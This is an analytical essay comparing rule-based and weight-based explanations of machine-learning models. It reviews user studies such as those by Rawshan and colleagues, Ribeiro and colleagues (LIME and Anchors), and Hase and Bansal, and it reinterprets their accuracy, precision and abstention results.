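Both sides in this dispute mostly measured how well a method predicts real outcomes, but an explanation of a model has to match the model's own predictions. A formula with equal weights that predicted defaults better than a lender's model would be a bad surrogate for it, because the formula would not reproduce the model's mistakes. The predictive results still matter indirectly. If a simple formula or tree is accurate enough, a lender can use it as the model and won't need a surrogate.

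Another argument for weights is that people already think in weights. Weighted sums imitate expert judgement well. In one study that Dawes reviews, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores. For 26 of them, a weighted sum fitted to their judgements was more accurate than they were, apparently because it applied their policy consistently.

But a formula can reproduce a person's answers without describing how the person reached them. Dawes acknowledges this, using the psychologist Paul Hoffman's term "paramorphic" for such a model. For the ellipses in the table, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of each attribute depended on the others. A plain sum with equal weights still had a correlation of 0.97 with the result. If a sum can match that formula so closely, its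 success at matching a psychologist's judgments is little evidence of how the psychologist reached them. Rawshan and colleagues note that weights fit the way people weigh factors and rules fit the way people sort things into categories, so either form could be called natural.

Neither claim establishes that lay users understand weights, and Dawes's account of human judgement gives reason to doubt that they do. He holds that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each counts for or against an outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. An explanation that lists weights without adding them up therefore leaves readers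 to do the combining, which people do badly.

A defender of weights can answer that the doctors had no weights to go by, which an explanation would supply. A display can also print the product of each weight and value, along with the total, so that the reader only has to see which attributes contributed most. Only tests on readers can show whether this works. Some results are encouraging, such as LIME's gain on income data in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

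### Reading too much into an explanation

A person can understand what an explanation contains and still draw false conclusions from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK. Most were lay users, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each participant saw one model that used health data, such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression that used seven attributes for 101 participants, and a decision tree that used three of those attributes for the other 99. The explanations described these models directly, so their fidelity was perfect.

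Everyone saw four explanations, each for a different disease and person. One was a bar chart of how important each attribute is to the model overall. Another was a map of how one person's prediction changes with two attributes. The third was a sentence naming a change that would reverse the prediction. The last was the model itself, either the tree or the regression equation with a table of its weights.

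Participants saw two statements with each explanation and could mark each one as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be judged from the explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* gives an example for the bar chart in the regression group. The first statement was that glucose is the model's most important factor, which the bars show to be true. The second was that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, which can't be inferred because the bars show the size of an attribute's influence but not its direction.

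| Explanation | Settled statement judged correctly | Open statement recognised as open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two attributes | 85% | about 24% |
| Change that reverses the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Random answers would have been right a third of the time, so the bars conveyed importance well but did a poor job of keeping people from inferring a direction. Participants who made that mistake were also more confident in their answers than those who avoided it. They had rated the bars 1.8 points easier to understand than the full model on a seven-point scale.

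Some of this may be due to participants' reluctance to choose "cannot infer". They chose it for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

The bars for the regression also lacked the weights' plus and minus signs, because Xuan and colleagues made them from absolute values. A reader who had seen a positive weight for BMI would have known that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk. The result is a strong argument against removing the signs to make a cleaner chart, but a weaker argument against using weights as explanations.

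The participants who saw the equation and its table could see the sign of each weight. Their settled statement tested direction, for example that lowering a person's glucose and BMI would lower the predicted risk, and only about half of them judged it correctly. That is a poor result for a form of explanation whose main advantage is that it shows direction. Their open statement was that raising blood pressure and BMI together would lower the risk. Presumably the two weights had opposite signs, so the answer depended on how much each value rose. About a third recognised this, which suggests that most did not grasp how one attribute offsets another.

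The tree group did no better, also judging the settled statement correctly about half the time. The estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a gap of about 13 percentage points in either direction. However, the two groups judged different statements. The tree group had to work out how a specific change would affect one person's prediction, while the weights group only had to judge a direction.

Across all four explanations, the regression group was somewhat better at noticing what it could not infer. Readers of the tree tended to assume that the attribute in the first question was the most important, which does not follow from its position. Someone reading the wine tree could assume this about alcohol just because it comes first.

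## The case that the better form depends on the data

Rawshan and colleagues hold that the better form depends on the task and on the data behind the model.

A weighted sum assumes that more of an attribute always moves the score in the same direction, a condition Dawes also required of his crude formulas. The cap size of mushrooms can violate this condition. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, turned an identification guide into a table of species. Jelly babies, with caps 1 to 1.5 cm across, are listed as poisonous, a class that also includes inedible mushrooms. Common morels, at 3 to 8 cm, are edible, and fly agarics, at 10 to 20 cm, are poisonous. Because the edible species is in the middle, a weight for cap size can't separate it from the other two, but a decision tree can do so with two thresholds, such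 as 2 cm and 9 cm.

The claim is that weights are the better explanation when the pattern in the data is close to linear, and rules are better when it isn't. A pattern is linear if a weighted sum can describe it.

The better form could depend on the data for two reasons. Weights fitted to a nonlinear model may have low fidelity, so even someone who reads them perfectly is often wrong about the model. Or the weights may be accurate enough, but people find them harder to use on nonlinear data. Rawshan and colleagues kept fidelity equal, so their experiment bears only on the second possibility.

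### The 2026 experiment

Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people (median age 36) through Prolific and paid each £7 for a session that averaged 51 minutes. Participants predicted how a small neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The network correctly classified 85.0% of the test wines and 78.2% of the test mushrooms.

Participants got rules, weights, or a mix in which the form was chosen at random on each trial. Small explanations were a tree two comparisons deep or a formula with three weights, and large ones were a tree three comparisons deep or a formula with six weights. Each of the 12 combinations of data, form and size had about 28 participants.

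Each participant did 40 trials of forward simulation. They saw a case, with the explanation on some trials and without it on others, and predicted whether the network would answer "Type 1" or "Type 2". Then they learned its actual answer. On trials with weights, the screen showed the values and the weights but not the products or the total, so participants had to calculate or estimate them. On trials with rules, they had to find the path through the tree themselves.

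Guessing would have scored 50%, and following either explanation perfectly would have scored 90%.

| Data | Form | Explanation shown | Explanation hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | Rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine | Weights | no significant difference from hidden | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms | Rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 65.6% | no significant difference from shown |

Rawshan and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 200 times. People did significantly worse without the tree on both datasets, by 10.9 points on wine and 14.8 on mushrooms. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference to the weights group or the mixed group. Size had no significant effect either, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis.

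They also found a significant difference between the two forms on each dataset. On the wine data, users scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules when the explanation was hidden. On the mushroom data, they scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights when the explanation was shown. The researchers concluded that weights suit the wine data better and rules suit the mushroom data better.

Guessing makes the gap on mushrooms look smaller than it is, because it raises the lower score more. If people either applied the explanation correctly or guessed, they applied the tree on about 72% of trials and the weights on about 39%.

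### Reading or remembering

These two gaps don't make a fair comparison between wine and mushrooms because they come from different viewing conditions. The weights group did better on wine when participants couldn't see the explanation, while the rules group did better on mushrooms when they could. Weights had no significant lead on either dataset when the explanation was visible, and rules had no significant lead on either when it was hidden.

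So most of the results would also fit a simpler claim, that rules are better for reading and weights are better for remembering. If that is right, then whatever the data look like, an applicant reading a refusal letter should get rules, and a doctor who has to recall the explanation at the bedside should get weights.

The data may still matter. People who could see the tree did about equally well on wine (74.8%) and mushrooms (78.7%). People who could see the weights seem to have done worse on mushrooms than on wine. They scored 65.6% on mushrooms and probably around 72% on wine, given that hiding the weights made no significant difference there. But nobody has shown that this difference between the datasets is more than chance. Finding a significant gap on one dataset and no significant gap on the other doesn't establish that the gaps differ. That requires a separate test, and the statistical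 model that Rawshan and colleagues describe has no term for the dataset.

It is also unclear how much participants remembered of the explanations. They saw the network's answer after every trial, so they could have learned that strong wines tend to be Type 2 without any explanation. Separating this learning from memory of the explanations would have required a group that never saw one.

The same team ran a companion experiment that had one. As Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) report in *CoAX*, 335 people predicted a model's output for wine, forest cover or income, from five attributes. One group saw local weights, drawn as bars that show how far each attribute pushes this particular case towards one type or the other. Another group saw no explanation at any point. (A third saw bars without directions.)

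| Data | Bars shown | Bars hidden | Never saw bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Forest cover | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |

People who had never seen an explanation scored 61.3% on wine. The rules group in the main experiment scored about the same, 63.9%, with the tree hidden, so they may have been relying on feedback and remembering little of the tree. This is only weak evidence, because the two experiments differ in training and in the number of attributes.

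The companion experiment also limits the claim that weights are easy to remember. When the bars were hidden, people did 17 points worse on wine and 38 points worse on forest cover. The likely reason is that local weights change from case to case, whereas the global weights in the main experiment were the same few numbers on every trial. People may find any short list easy to remember if it never changes, and they might remember a tree with two or three thresholds just as well.

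### Is wine more linear than mushrooms?

The wine data come from Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues (2009). *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* used eleven laboratory measurements to predict tasters' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. It tested a linear regression and two methods that can follow curved patterns, a neural network and a support vector machine. If those two do much better than the regression, the data are probably nonlinear.

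| Predictions within half a grade | Linear regression | Neural network | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red wine | 59.1% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| White wine | 51.7% | 52.6% | 64.6% |

Of the two wine datasets, only the red is close to linear by this measure. It isn't obvious which one Rawshan and colleagues used. They report 4,898 wines, which is the number of white wines in the original data, but they told participants in the tutorial that the wine was red.

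The ranges on the participants' screens settle it, I think it is fair to say, in favour of red.

The scale for vinegar taint starts at 0.31 g/L and the scale for sulphates at 0.5 g/L, which are roughly the averages for white wine. If the wines had been white, about half would have fallen below the bottom of each scale.

There is reasonable support for calling the wine data linear. Cortez and colleagues' neural network predicted red wine quality no better than a weighted sum did, and a network trained to separate high from low quality would probably also behave much like a weighted sum.

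Wagner and colleagues generated 353 imaginary mushrooms for each of 173 species by drawing at random from the features listed in the guide. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified every mushroom correctly, but logistic regression made mistakes. The researchers concluded that the data are "not linearly separable", meaning that no weighted sum of the features classifies every mushroom correctly.

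That conclusion alone doesn't distinguish the mushroom data from the wine data, since no method came close to sorting the wines correctly either. The flexible method's lead over the linear one is better evidence. But Rawshan and colleagues kept only six of the 20 attributes that Wagner and colleagues used to describe each mushroom. With those six, the neural network was right only 78.2% of the time, so much of the original pattern was lost. The remaining pattern could be either more linear or less linear than the one in the full data.

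Other results fit the claim badly. In the companion experiment, the forest cover model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and can be highly nonlinear. Yet people did best on it when shown weights, at 94.7%. Those were local weights, which can work for a nonlinear model, so the claim can only be about global weights. On wine, participants who seemed to concentrate on each case's most important attributes did poorly, and Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the linear explanations may have misled them. That is odd, because the wine dataset is supposed to suit weights, although these explanations were local and came from a different network.

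The tree's win in Slack's experiment is awkward for the claim as well, because most of those datasets had tilted boundaries.

### What equal fidelity leaves out

Even if the mushroom network was nonlinear, it isn't clear why that would have hurt the participants. Someone who multiplied and added correctly would have scored 90%, the same as with the tree, but the weights group scored 65.6%, so most of the loss came from how people used the weights.

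Nonlinearity could have mattered by making shortcuts less reliable. A reader who skips the arithmetic and goes by one or two attributes will do well if each nearly always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and the feedback will reinforce the habit. On the mushroom data, the same shortcut might fail more often, making the feedback confusing. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test that varies only the shape of the data.

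The case for matching the form to the data is stronger outside the laboratory, where rules and weights are rarely equally faithful to the model. A designer can't pick only the mushrooms on which the weights are right, and a small tree can follow a slanted boundary between classes only roughly.

A rough calculation shows how fidelity and readability trade off, again assuming that people who don't apply an explanation correctly guess. On wine, participants applied the visible tree on about 62% of trials. If they scored 72.3% using weights with 90% fidelity, the tree would lose its small lead once its fidelity fell below about 86%. On mushrooms, participants used the weights so poorly that they would have scored only about 70% even if the weights had perfect fidelity. They would have done better with a tree whose fidelity was above about 77%.

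A designer shouldn't choose a weighted sum over rules only because it imitates the model slightly better. A few points of fidelity can justify the choice when people understand both forms about equally well, but not when they struggle with one of them.

### Other differences between the two datasets

With only two datasets, any difference between them could explain the results. Rawshan and colleagues mention that the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. This probably explains little, because doubling the number of weights or adding a level to the tree had no significant effect, and people did only 3.9 points better with the visible mushroom tree than with the wine tree.

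The size of the numbers is a more serious rival explanation. Rawshan and colleagues analysed the results with CoXAM, their computer model of how people use explanations, and argued that wine involves larger numbers, which make mental arithmetic harder. On this account, people reading about wine gave up calculating and relied on a rough impression of high and low values, which worked better for wine, while people reading about mushrooms were more willing to calculate.

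If that is right, the difference has little to do with linearity and would be easy to change, since multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. But the mushroom numbers may not have been small. In interviews before the experiment, one student remembered the weight for bruising as minus 500, and another divided 290 by 90 to work out a change in height.

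### A hint in the tutorial

The tutorials may have helped the weights group on wine. The weights tutorial offered a "possible shortcut", focusing on the attributes that usually contribute most. Its example came from the wine model, where high vinegar taint usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high.

The hint summarizes the formula well in one sentence, with no numbers to forget. Someone who remembered only the hint could classify many wines with the weights hidden, which is the condition in which weights beat rules.

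The tutorial for rules explained how to follow the tree but offered no shortcut, such as which attribute to check first and which answer usually follows. It also told participants that they did not need to copy the explanation down because they would see it again. That is sensible advice for an experiment on memory, but the tutorial for weights didn't include it. An online participant can easily write down six weights, and the experimenters would have mistaken this for a good memory.

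It is hard to say how much this mattered. The printed tutorial for rules refers back to "the previous explanation", so it may have been the version for people who saw both forms, and the rules group may have read a slightly different one. The hint can't explain why the tree did so much better than the weights on mushrooms. But it weakens the evidence from the 8.4-point lead on wine, the only significant lead weights had in forward simulation.

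### Who passed the screening

Before the trials, participants answered questions about the screen and the explanations. They had to say, for example, whether the weights vary from case to case (they don't) and whether the explanation always matches the AI (it doesn't). Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed this test, so only 53% of those who took it went on to the experiment.

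This is low even for such studies. The companion experiment kept 67% of its participants, and Rawshan and colleagues cite two others that kept 71% and 76%. Screening makes sense because people who click through a tutorial without reading it add only noise. But some of the 300 must have read the tutorial without understanding it, and they are lay users too. A bank that sends explanations to its customers can't exclude the half who would fail a quiz on them.

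The results therefore describe people who can learn to read an explanation from a short tutorial. The two forms could rank differently among everyone else. If each group answered questions only about its own form, and more people failed the questions about weights, the people left in the weights group would have been unusually capable. Slack and colleagues screened much more lightly and kept 93% of their participants, and in that broader group the tree did better than logistic regression.

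## What counts as understanding: two experiments that disagree

Slack's and Rawshan's participants had to answer every case, even when guessing, whereas people outside an experiment can say they don't know. Someone who notices that an explanation doesn't apply arguably understands it better than someone who always has an answer. Two experiments compared rules and weights on the same income data. Rules looked better than weights in the one that accepted "I don't know" as an answer, but worse in the one that didn't.

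Both experiments used LIME for weights and Anchors for rules, two local methods that the same three researchers developed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places them at opposite ends of the range of local surrogates and notes that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain one prediction of any model without looking inside it. Suppose a model predicts that a certain woman earns at most $50,000 a year. LIME generates thousands of altered copies of her record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies that resemble her count for more:

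closeness = e^(−distance² / σ²)

The designer picks σ, which determines how local the explanation is. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an exact copy, and one at twice that distance counts less than 2%. The best weights are those with the smallest total, over all the copies, of

closeness × (model's output − formula's output)²

The designer also limits how many attributes can have a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that laymen may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted attributes than with the kinds of model that experts can read, but didn't test this.

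LIME's formulas take less arithmetic than the wine formula, because LIME first turns the attributes into yes-or-no statements, such as "married" or "the review contains the word *best*". The reader starts from a baseline and adds the weight of each statement that is true. *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which reports the second experiment, gives an example for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The baseline is 0.54, to which "look" adds 0.15 and "best" adds 0.10, while "teenagers", "they" and "cynical" subtract 0.08, 0.12 and 0.18. The total is 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the review is classified as negative.

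The formula doesn't show how far from the original case it stays accurate. If a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME may give "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will get the wrong answer.

### How Anchors works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tried to fix this in *Anchors* by explaining a prediction with a rule, called an anchor. The rule consists of conditions that are true of the case, chosen so that the prediction almost never changes while they hold. For the two reviews, "not" and "bad" together anchor the positive prediction, and "not" and "good" together anchor the negative one. For one low-income prediction, the anchor was that the person had never married and had no capital gains or losses.

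Two numbers describe an anchor:

precision = share of the cases meeting its conditions that get the same prediction

coverage = share of all cases that meet its conditions

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people have never married and have no capital gains or losses. The anchor's coverage is then 30%. If the model predicts a low income for 291 of those 300, the anchor's precision is 97%.

The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everyone, and adds one condition at a time. To estimate a rule's precision, the program holds the attributes in the rule fixed, fills in the rest from real records, and runs the model on the results. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage. Among the rules estimated with confidence to be at least 95% precise, it picks the one with the widest coverage. Without that last step, the program could return a rule that repeats every attribute of the original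 case, which would be perfectly precise but useless for anyone else.

An anchor is a sufficient condition. When a person doesn't meet it, the reader can't conclude that the prediction is different.

Anchors also become unwieldy for close decisions. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age group and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be better in such cases, since the anchor shows little except that the decision was close.

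### The 2018 experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the two methods on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, so none were lay users in the sense used here. Each student worked with two datasets, seeing LIME for one and Anchors for the other. One dataset was the income data, and the other was rcdv, for which the model predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again.

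Students first browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. The instructions were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The researchers again reported coverage and precision, this time for the students. A student's coverage is the share of cases they answered with something other than "I don't know", and their precision is the share of those answers that were correct.

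| Data | Explanations seen | Cases answered | Precision | Seconds per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income | One, LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income | One, Anchors | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Income | Two, LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 |
| Income | Two, Anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism | One, LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
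| Recidivism | One, Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | Two, LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism | Two, Anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 |

After seeing one explanation on the income data, students given an anchor answered fewer than half the cases but made no mistakes, while students given a LIME explanation answered nearly all of them and got almost a third of their answers wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that Anchors gives people higher precision for less effort. They argue that people who are often confident and wrong can hardly claim to understand a model.

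The speed is impressive, though some of it may come from the abstentions. A reader of a rule can answer "I don't know" after finding one unmet condition, whereas a reader of LIME has to add up the weights whatever they answer.

The precision result is less consistent than it looks. Anchors led to much higher precision after one explanation on income and after two on recidivism, but LIME was slightly ahead in the other two comparisons. A second LIME explanation raised precision by 22 points on income and lowered it by 25 on recidivism. Each group had about 13 students, who saw one or two explanations, so the results depend a lot on who took part and which cases the researchers chose to explain.

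The choice of anchor could be especially important. In the same paper's computer simulations, an average anchor on the income data covered only about one person in ten, yet students answered 43% of cases after seeing one. They may have seen an unusually broad anchor. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the work by the same researchers, reports broad anchors for an income model, the best two of which together covered 65% of cases.

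### What "I don't know" is worth

Whether Anchors won on the income data depends on how one scores the abstentions. If they count as failures, the score is the share of all cases that a student answered correctly:

Anchors: 43.1% × 100.0% = 43.1%

LIME: 89.2% × 68.3% = 60.9%

LIME wins by 18 points. But students who had to answer everything would have got some of the remaining cases right by luck. If they had flipped a coin, they would have gained half of their abstentions:

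Anchors: 43.1% + 56.9% / 2 = 71.6%

LIME: 60.9% + 10.8% / 2 = 66.3%

Now Anchors wins by five points, with the same students and the same answers. The table gives both totals for each comparison.

| Data and explanations seen | All cases, LIME | All cases, Anchors | With coin flips, LIME | With coin flips, Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, one | 61% | 43% | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | 71% | 54% | 81% | 73% |
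| Recidivism, one | 54% | 24% | 77% | 62% |
| Recidivism, two | 46% | 43% | 64% | 71% |

LIME wins all four comparisons if abstentions count as failures, and two of the four with coin flips.

These totals are approximate because they come from multiplying averages. Thirteen students with ten cases each make 130 cases, and answering 89.2% of them gives 116 answers. No whole number of correct answers out of 116 comes to 68.3%, so the published precision is probably an average of each student's own percentage. A student who answered two cases would then count as much as one who answered all ten, so the true totals could be somewhat higher or lower.

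A third option is to give a point for each right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for each wrong answer. On income, after one explanation, students gave about 18 more right answers per 100 cases with LIME than with Anchors, but also about 28 more wrong ones. Anchors scores higher if the penalty is more than about 0.63 points. On recidivism, after one explanation, no reasonable penalty would put Anchors ahead, because students made hardly any mistakes with either method.

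Assuming that readers guess at random when an anchor doesn't apply may underestimate how well they can predict the model with Anchors. Suppose that a model predicts low incomes for half of all people, and that an anchor for low income covers 43% of people and is always right. The anchor then misses the 7% of people who are also predicted to have low incomes. A reader who answers "low" when the anchor applies and "high" when it doesn't would be right 93% of the time. The anchor alone doesn't justify answering "high" when it doesn't apply, but a student forced to answer might well have done so.

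An anchor may also make people too cautious. Before seeing any explanation of the recidivism model, students answered 63.5% of cases and got 83.1% of those right. After seeing one anchor, they answered only 24.6%. Many students apparently stopped giving answers that would mostly have been correct.

LIME has the opposite problem. In simulations on the income data, a reader who applied one LIME formula to everybody was right about 80% of the time. A second simulated reader, who used the formula only when the result was clear enough, matched the precision of Anchors while covering about twice as many people, so the formula contained plenty of usable information. But the researchers found the cutoff for "clear enough" by looking at the test answers, which a real reader can't do. On a third dataset, about loans, the second reader covered fewer people than Anchors even with this advantage.

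### The 2020 experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal required participants to give an answer for every case, because they thought accepting "I don't know" favours overly narrow explanations. They tested five methods, including LIME and Anchors, on the income data and on film reviews.

Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not lay users either. The researchers required this background because the explanations involve probabilities and other quantitative ideas. They also trained the students and screened out two who scored poorly on a test of whether they understood the explanations.

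For forward simulation, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations added, then predicted the same new cases a second time. A method's score is the change in accuracy between the two attempts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this before-and-after design to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

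Keeping the explained cases apart from the test cases matters because a LIME display includes the total, which gives away the prediction, so a student who saw it for a test case could just copy the answer. But the separation also made the test harder, because students had to remember what they learned from 16 explanations and apply it to other people, which some said was difficult.

Hase and Bansal also chose the test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the rest. A student who ignored the model and guessed who really earns over $50,000 would predict the model's output no better than chance. The 2018 experiment used random cases, so general knowledge could have helped. This may be one reason students did so well on recidivism before seeing any explanation.

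In the counterfactual test, the experimenters chose how to alter each case. Students saw the model's original prediction and guessed its output for the altered case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | LIME | Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income data, both tests | +11.25 (p = .014) | +5.01 (p = .234) |
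| Film reviews, both tests | +0.99 (p = .834) | +1.71 (p = .704) |
| Forward simulation, both datasets | +5.70 (p = .197) | +0.86 (p = .869) |
| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | +5.25 (p = .309) | +5.66 (p = .140) |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large, in either direction, if the explanations made no difference. On the income data, where students averaged 70.7% without explanations, only LIME's gain is statistically significant.

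Students might have improved anyway, because they were seeing the same cases and questions a second time. No group repeated the test without explanations. But on the income data, students given two of the other methods gained only 1.7 and 0.3 points, so practice probably didn't help much.

### LIME did not clearly beat Anchors

Hase and Bansal compared LIME and Anchors each with having no explanation, but did not test the difference between the two, so the first row of the table does not establish that weights work better than rules. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points and the one for Anchors from about −4 to 14, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

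Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the two groups were independent, the difference of 6.2 points would have an interval from about −6 to +19 and a p-value of around .3. This is only a rough check, because all the students saw the same cases and ten of them took part twice. The result is compatible with anything from Anchors being somewhat better than LIME to LIME being much better than Anchors.

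The researchers collected only 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four students per combination. They also had ten chances to find a significant gain in this part of the analysis, so even if no method had any effect and the ten results were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as LIME's.

The other rows add little evidence for LIME. The two methods are practically tied on counterfactual simulation, and Anchors is slightly ahead on film reviews. LIME's lead in forward simulation is larger, but neither method's gain there is significant. The analysis by test combines the income data with the reviews, so it can't show whether LIME's gain on income came from one test or both.

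In the counterfactual test, an anchor doesn't help the reader when an edit removes the anchor's words. The model rated one film review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and students had to guess the new prediction, which was negative. LIME was no better here, because its five words had weights below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, which wrongly suggested that no small edit would matter. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were correct.

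### Two kinds of understanding

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In 2018, students with Anchors were mostly right when they chose to answer, and in 2020, students with LIME improved when they had to answer every question. Both results can be true because knowing which cases one can predict is a different skill from predicting as many cases as possible.

Each test can also mislead. Someone who answers one easy case correctly and abstains on the other nine has a precision of 100%, so precision means little unless we also know what share of the cases the person answered. When people have to answer every case, a lucky guess counts as much as a justified answer, and a reader who sees that the explanation doesn't apply gets no credit for it. A better test would require an answer to every case and ask how sure the person is, so that researchers could calculate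 both kinds of score from the same answers.

Neither experiment shows much about rules and weights in general. An anchor leaves some inputs uncovered because it is a sufficient condition for one prediction, but a decision tree covers every input. Similarly, users can be unsure where a LIME formula applies, but this uncertainty disappears when the formula is the model itself, as it was in Slack's experiment.

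Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) later compared the two methods on people closer to lay users in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* They recruited 818 people through Prolific, about three quarters of whom described themselves as beginners in machine learning or as having no knowledge of it. In the part of the study that compared existing methods, 438 people each saw one of six displays for a model that used the income data to recommend loans. Average comprehension scores were highest for LIME (41.2) and lowest for Anchors (23.0).

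The gap is large, but the questions favoured weights. People had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which attribute had the most predictive power, and which attributes pushed the model towards yes or no. The last question accounted for 27.8 of the 41.2 points that people scored with LIME. A LIME display shows the answer as coloured bars, while an anchor gives no direction or size for individual attributes. Anchors would probably have done much better if the questions had been about which changes would leave the decision the same. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that comprehension questions always depend partly on what a display is meant to convey.

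### Feeling that one understands

A simpler way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. In the 2018 experiment, 21 of the 26 students preferred Anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with it. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME, but they too were more precise with Anchors.

Hase and Bansal checked more systematically whether such judgements are reliable. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". On the income data, LIME got the highest average rating (5.36), followed by a display that combined several kinds of explanation (5.10) and Anchors (4.99). The combined display had raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. A method that explains a prediction by pointing to a similar known case got the lowest rating (4.20). Yet across both datasets, only this method significantly improved counterfactual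 simulation (by 9.5 points).

The researchers then tested whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer the related counterfactual question correctly. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. That range includes zero, so the ratings did not reliably predict correct answers, though a modest link is possible.

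Larger studies do find a weak link between how well people think they understand and how well they score. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the correlation was 0.33, which means that one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

Self-ratings are least useful when an explanation is bad. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were and had people predict the AI's decisions. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and those who agreed tended to predict its decisions somewhat better. When the explanations were 55% correct, predictions were substantially worse and no longer related to the ratings, but 37% of participants still agreed that they understood.

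## How people reason with rules and with weights

Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they used both rules and weights, because test scores and ratings don't show how a person gets from an explanation to an answer. Each student worked with either the wines or the mushrooms. With each form of explanation, they predicted the network's answer for ten cases, first with the explanation hidden and then with it visible, and learned the actual answer after each case. From the students' remarks, the researchers identified three strategies for forward simulation and four more for a later task in which students tried to change the prediction. They did not report how well the students did, because the experimenters had partly guided the students.

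### Three strategies

Some students calculated a rough score from the weights, rounding the numbers and skipping attributes that contributed little. One ignored pH and sulphur dioxide because their contributions were "just fractions of the values". For bottle C, with 10.9% alcohol and a taint of 0.31, such a reader might round to 11 and 0.3 and get 22 − 6 − 14 = 2, which means high quality. The exact score is 1.6, so rounding doesn't change the answer. But a wine with 10.9% alcohol and a taint of 0.38 has a score of 0.2, and rounding its values to 11 and 0.4 gives zero, which leaves the wine unclassified.

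Other students ignored the size of the weights and relied on an intuitive sense of how each attribute affected the prediction. They remembered whether an attribute counted for or against a prediction and looked at the on-screen bars to see whether its value was high or low. One student relied mostly on remembering that a mushroom's width has a negative weight and its height a positive one. After seeing some of the network's answers, another decided that sulphates mattered more than expected.

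This works well for bottle C. The taint bar is at its minimum and the alcohol bar is a little over half full, so both suggest high quality. Bottle B is harder, because its alcohol bar is only a quarter full and its taint bar is a fifth full. A reader who knows that taint matters more would probably answer "high", but the score is −2. The bars leave out the constant, which makes this formula so strict that even a wine in the middle of both scales scores −3.25. Someone who looks only at the bars has to learn how strict it is from feedback.

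With rules, students followed the tree from threshold to threshold, which gives "low" for bottle C.

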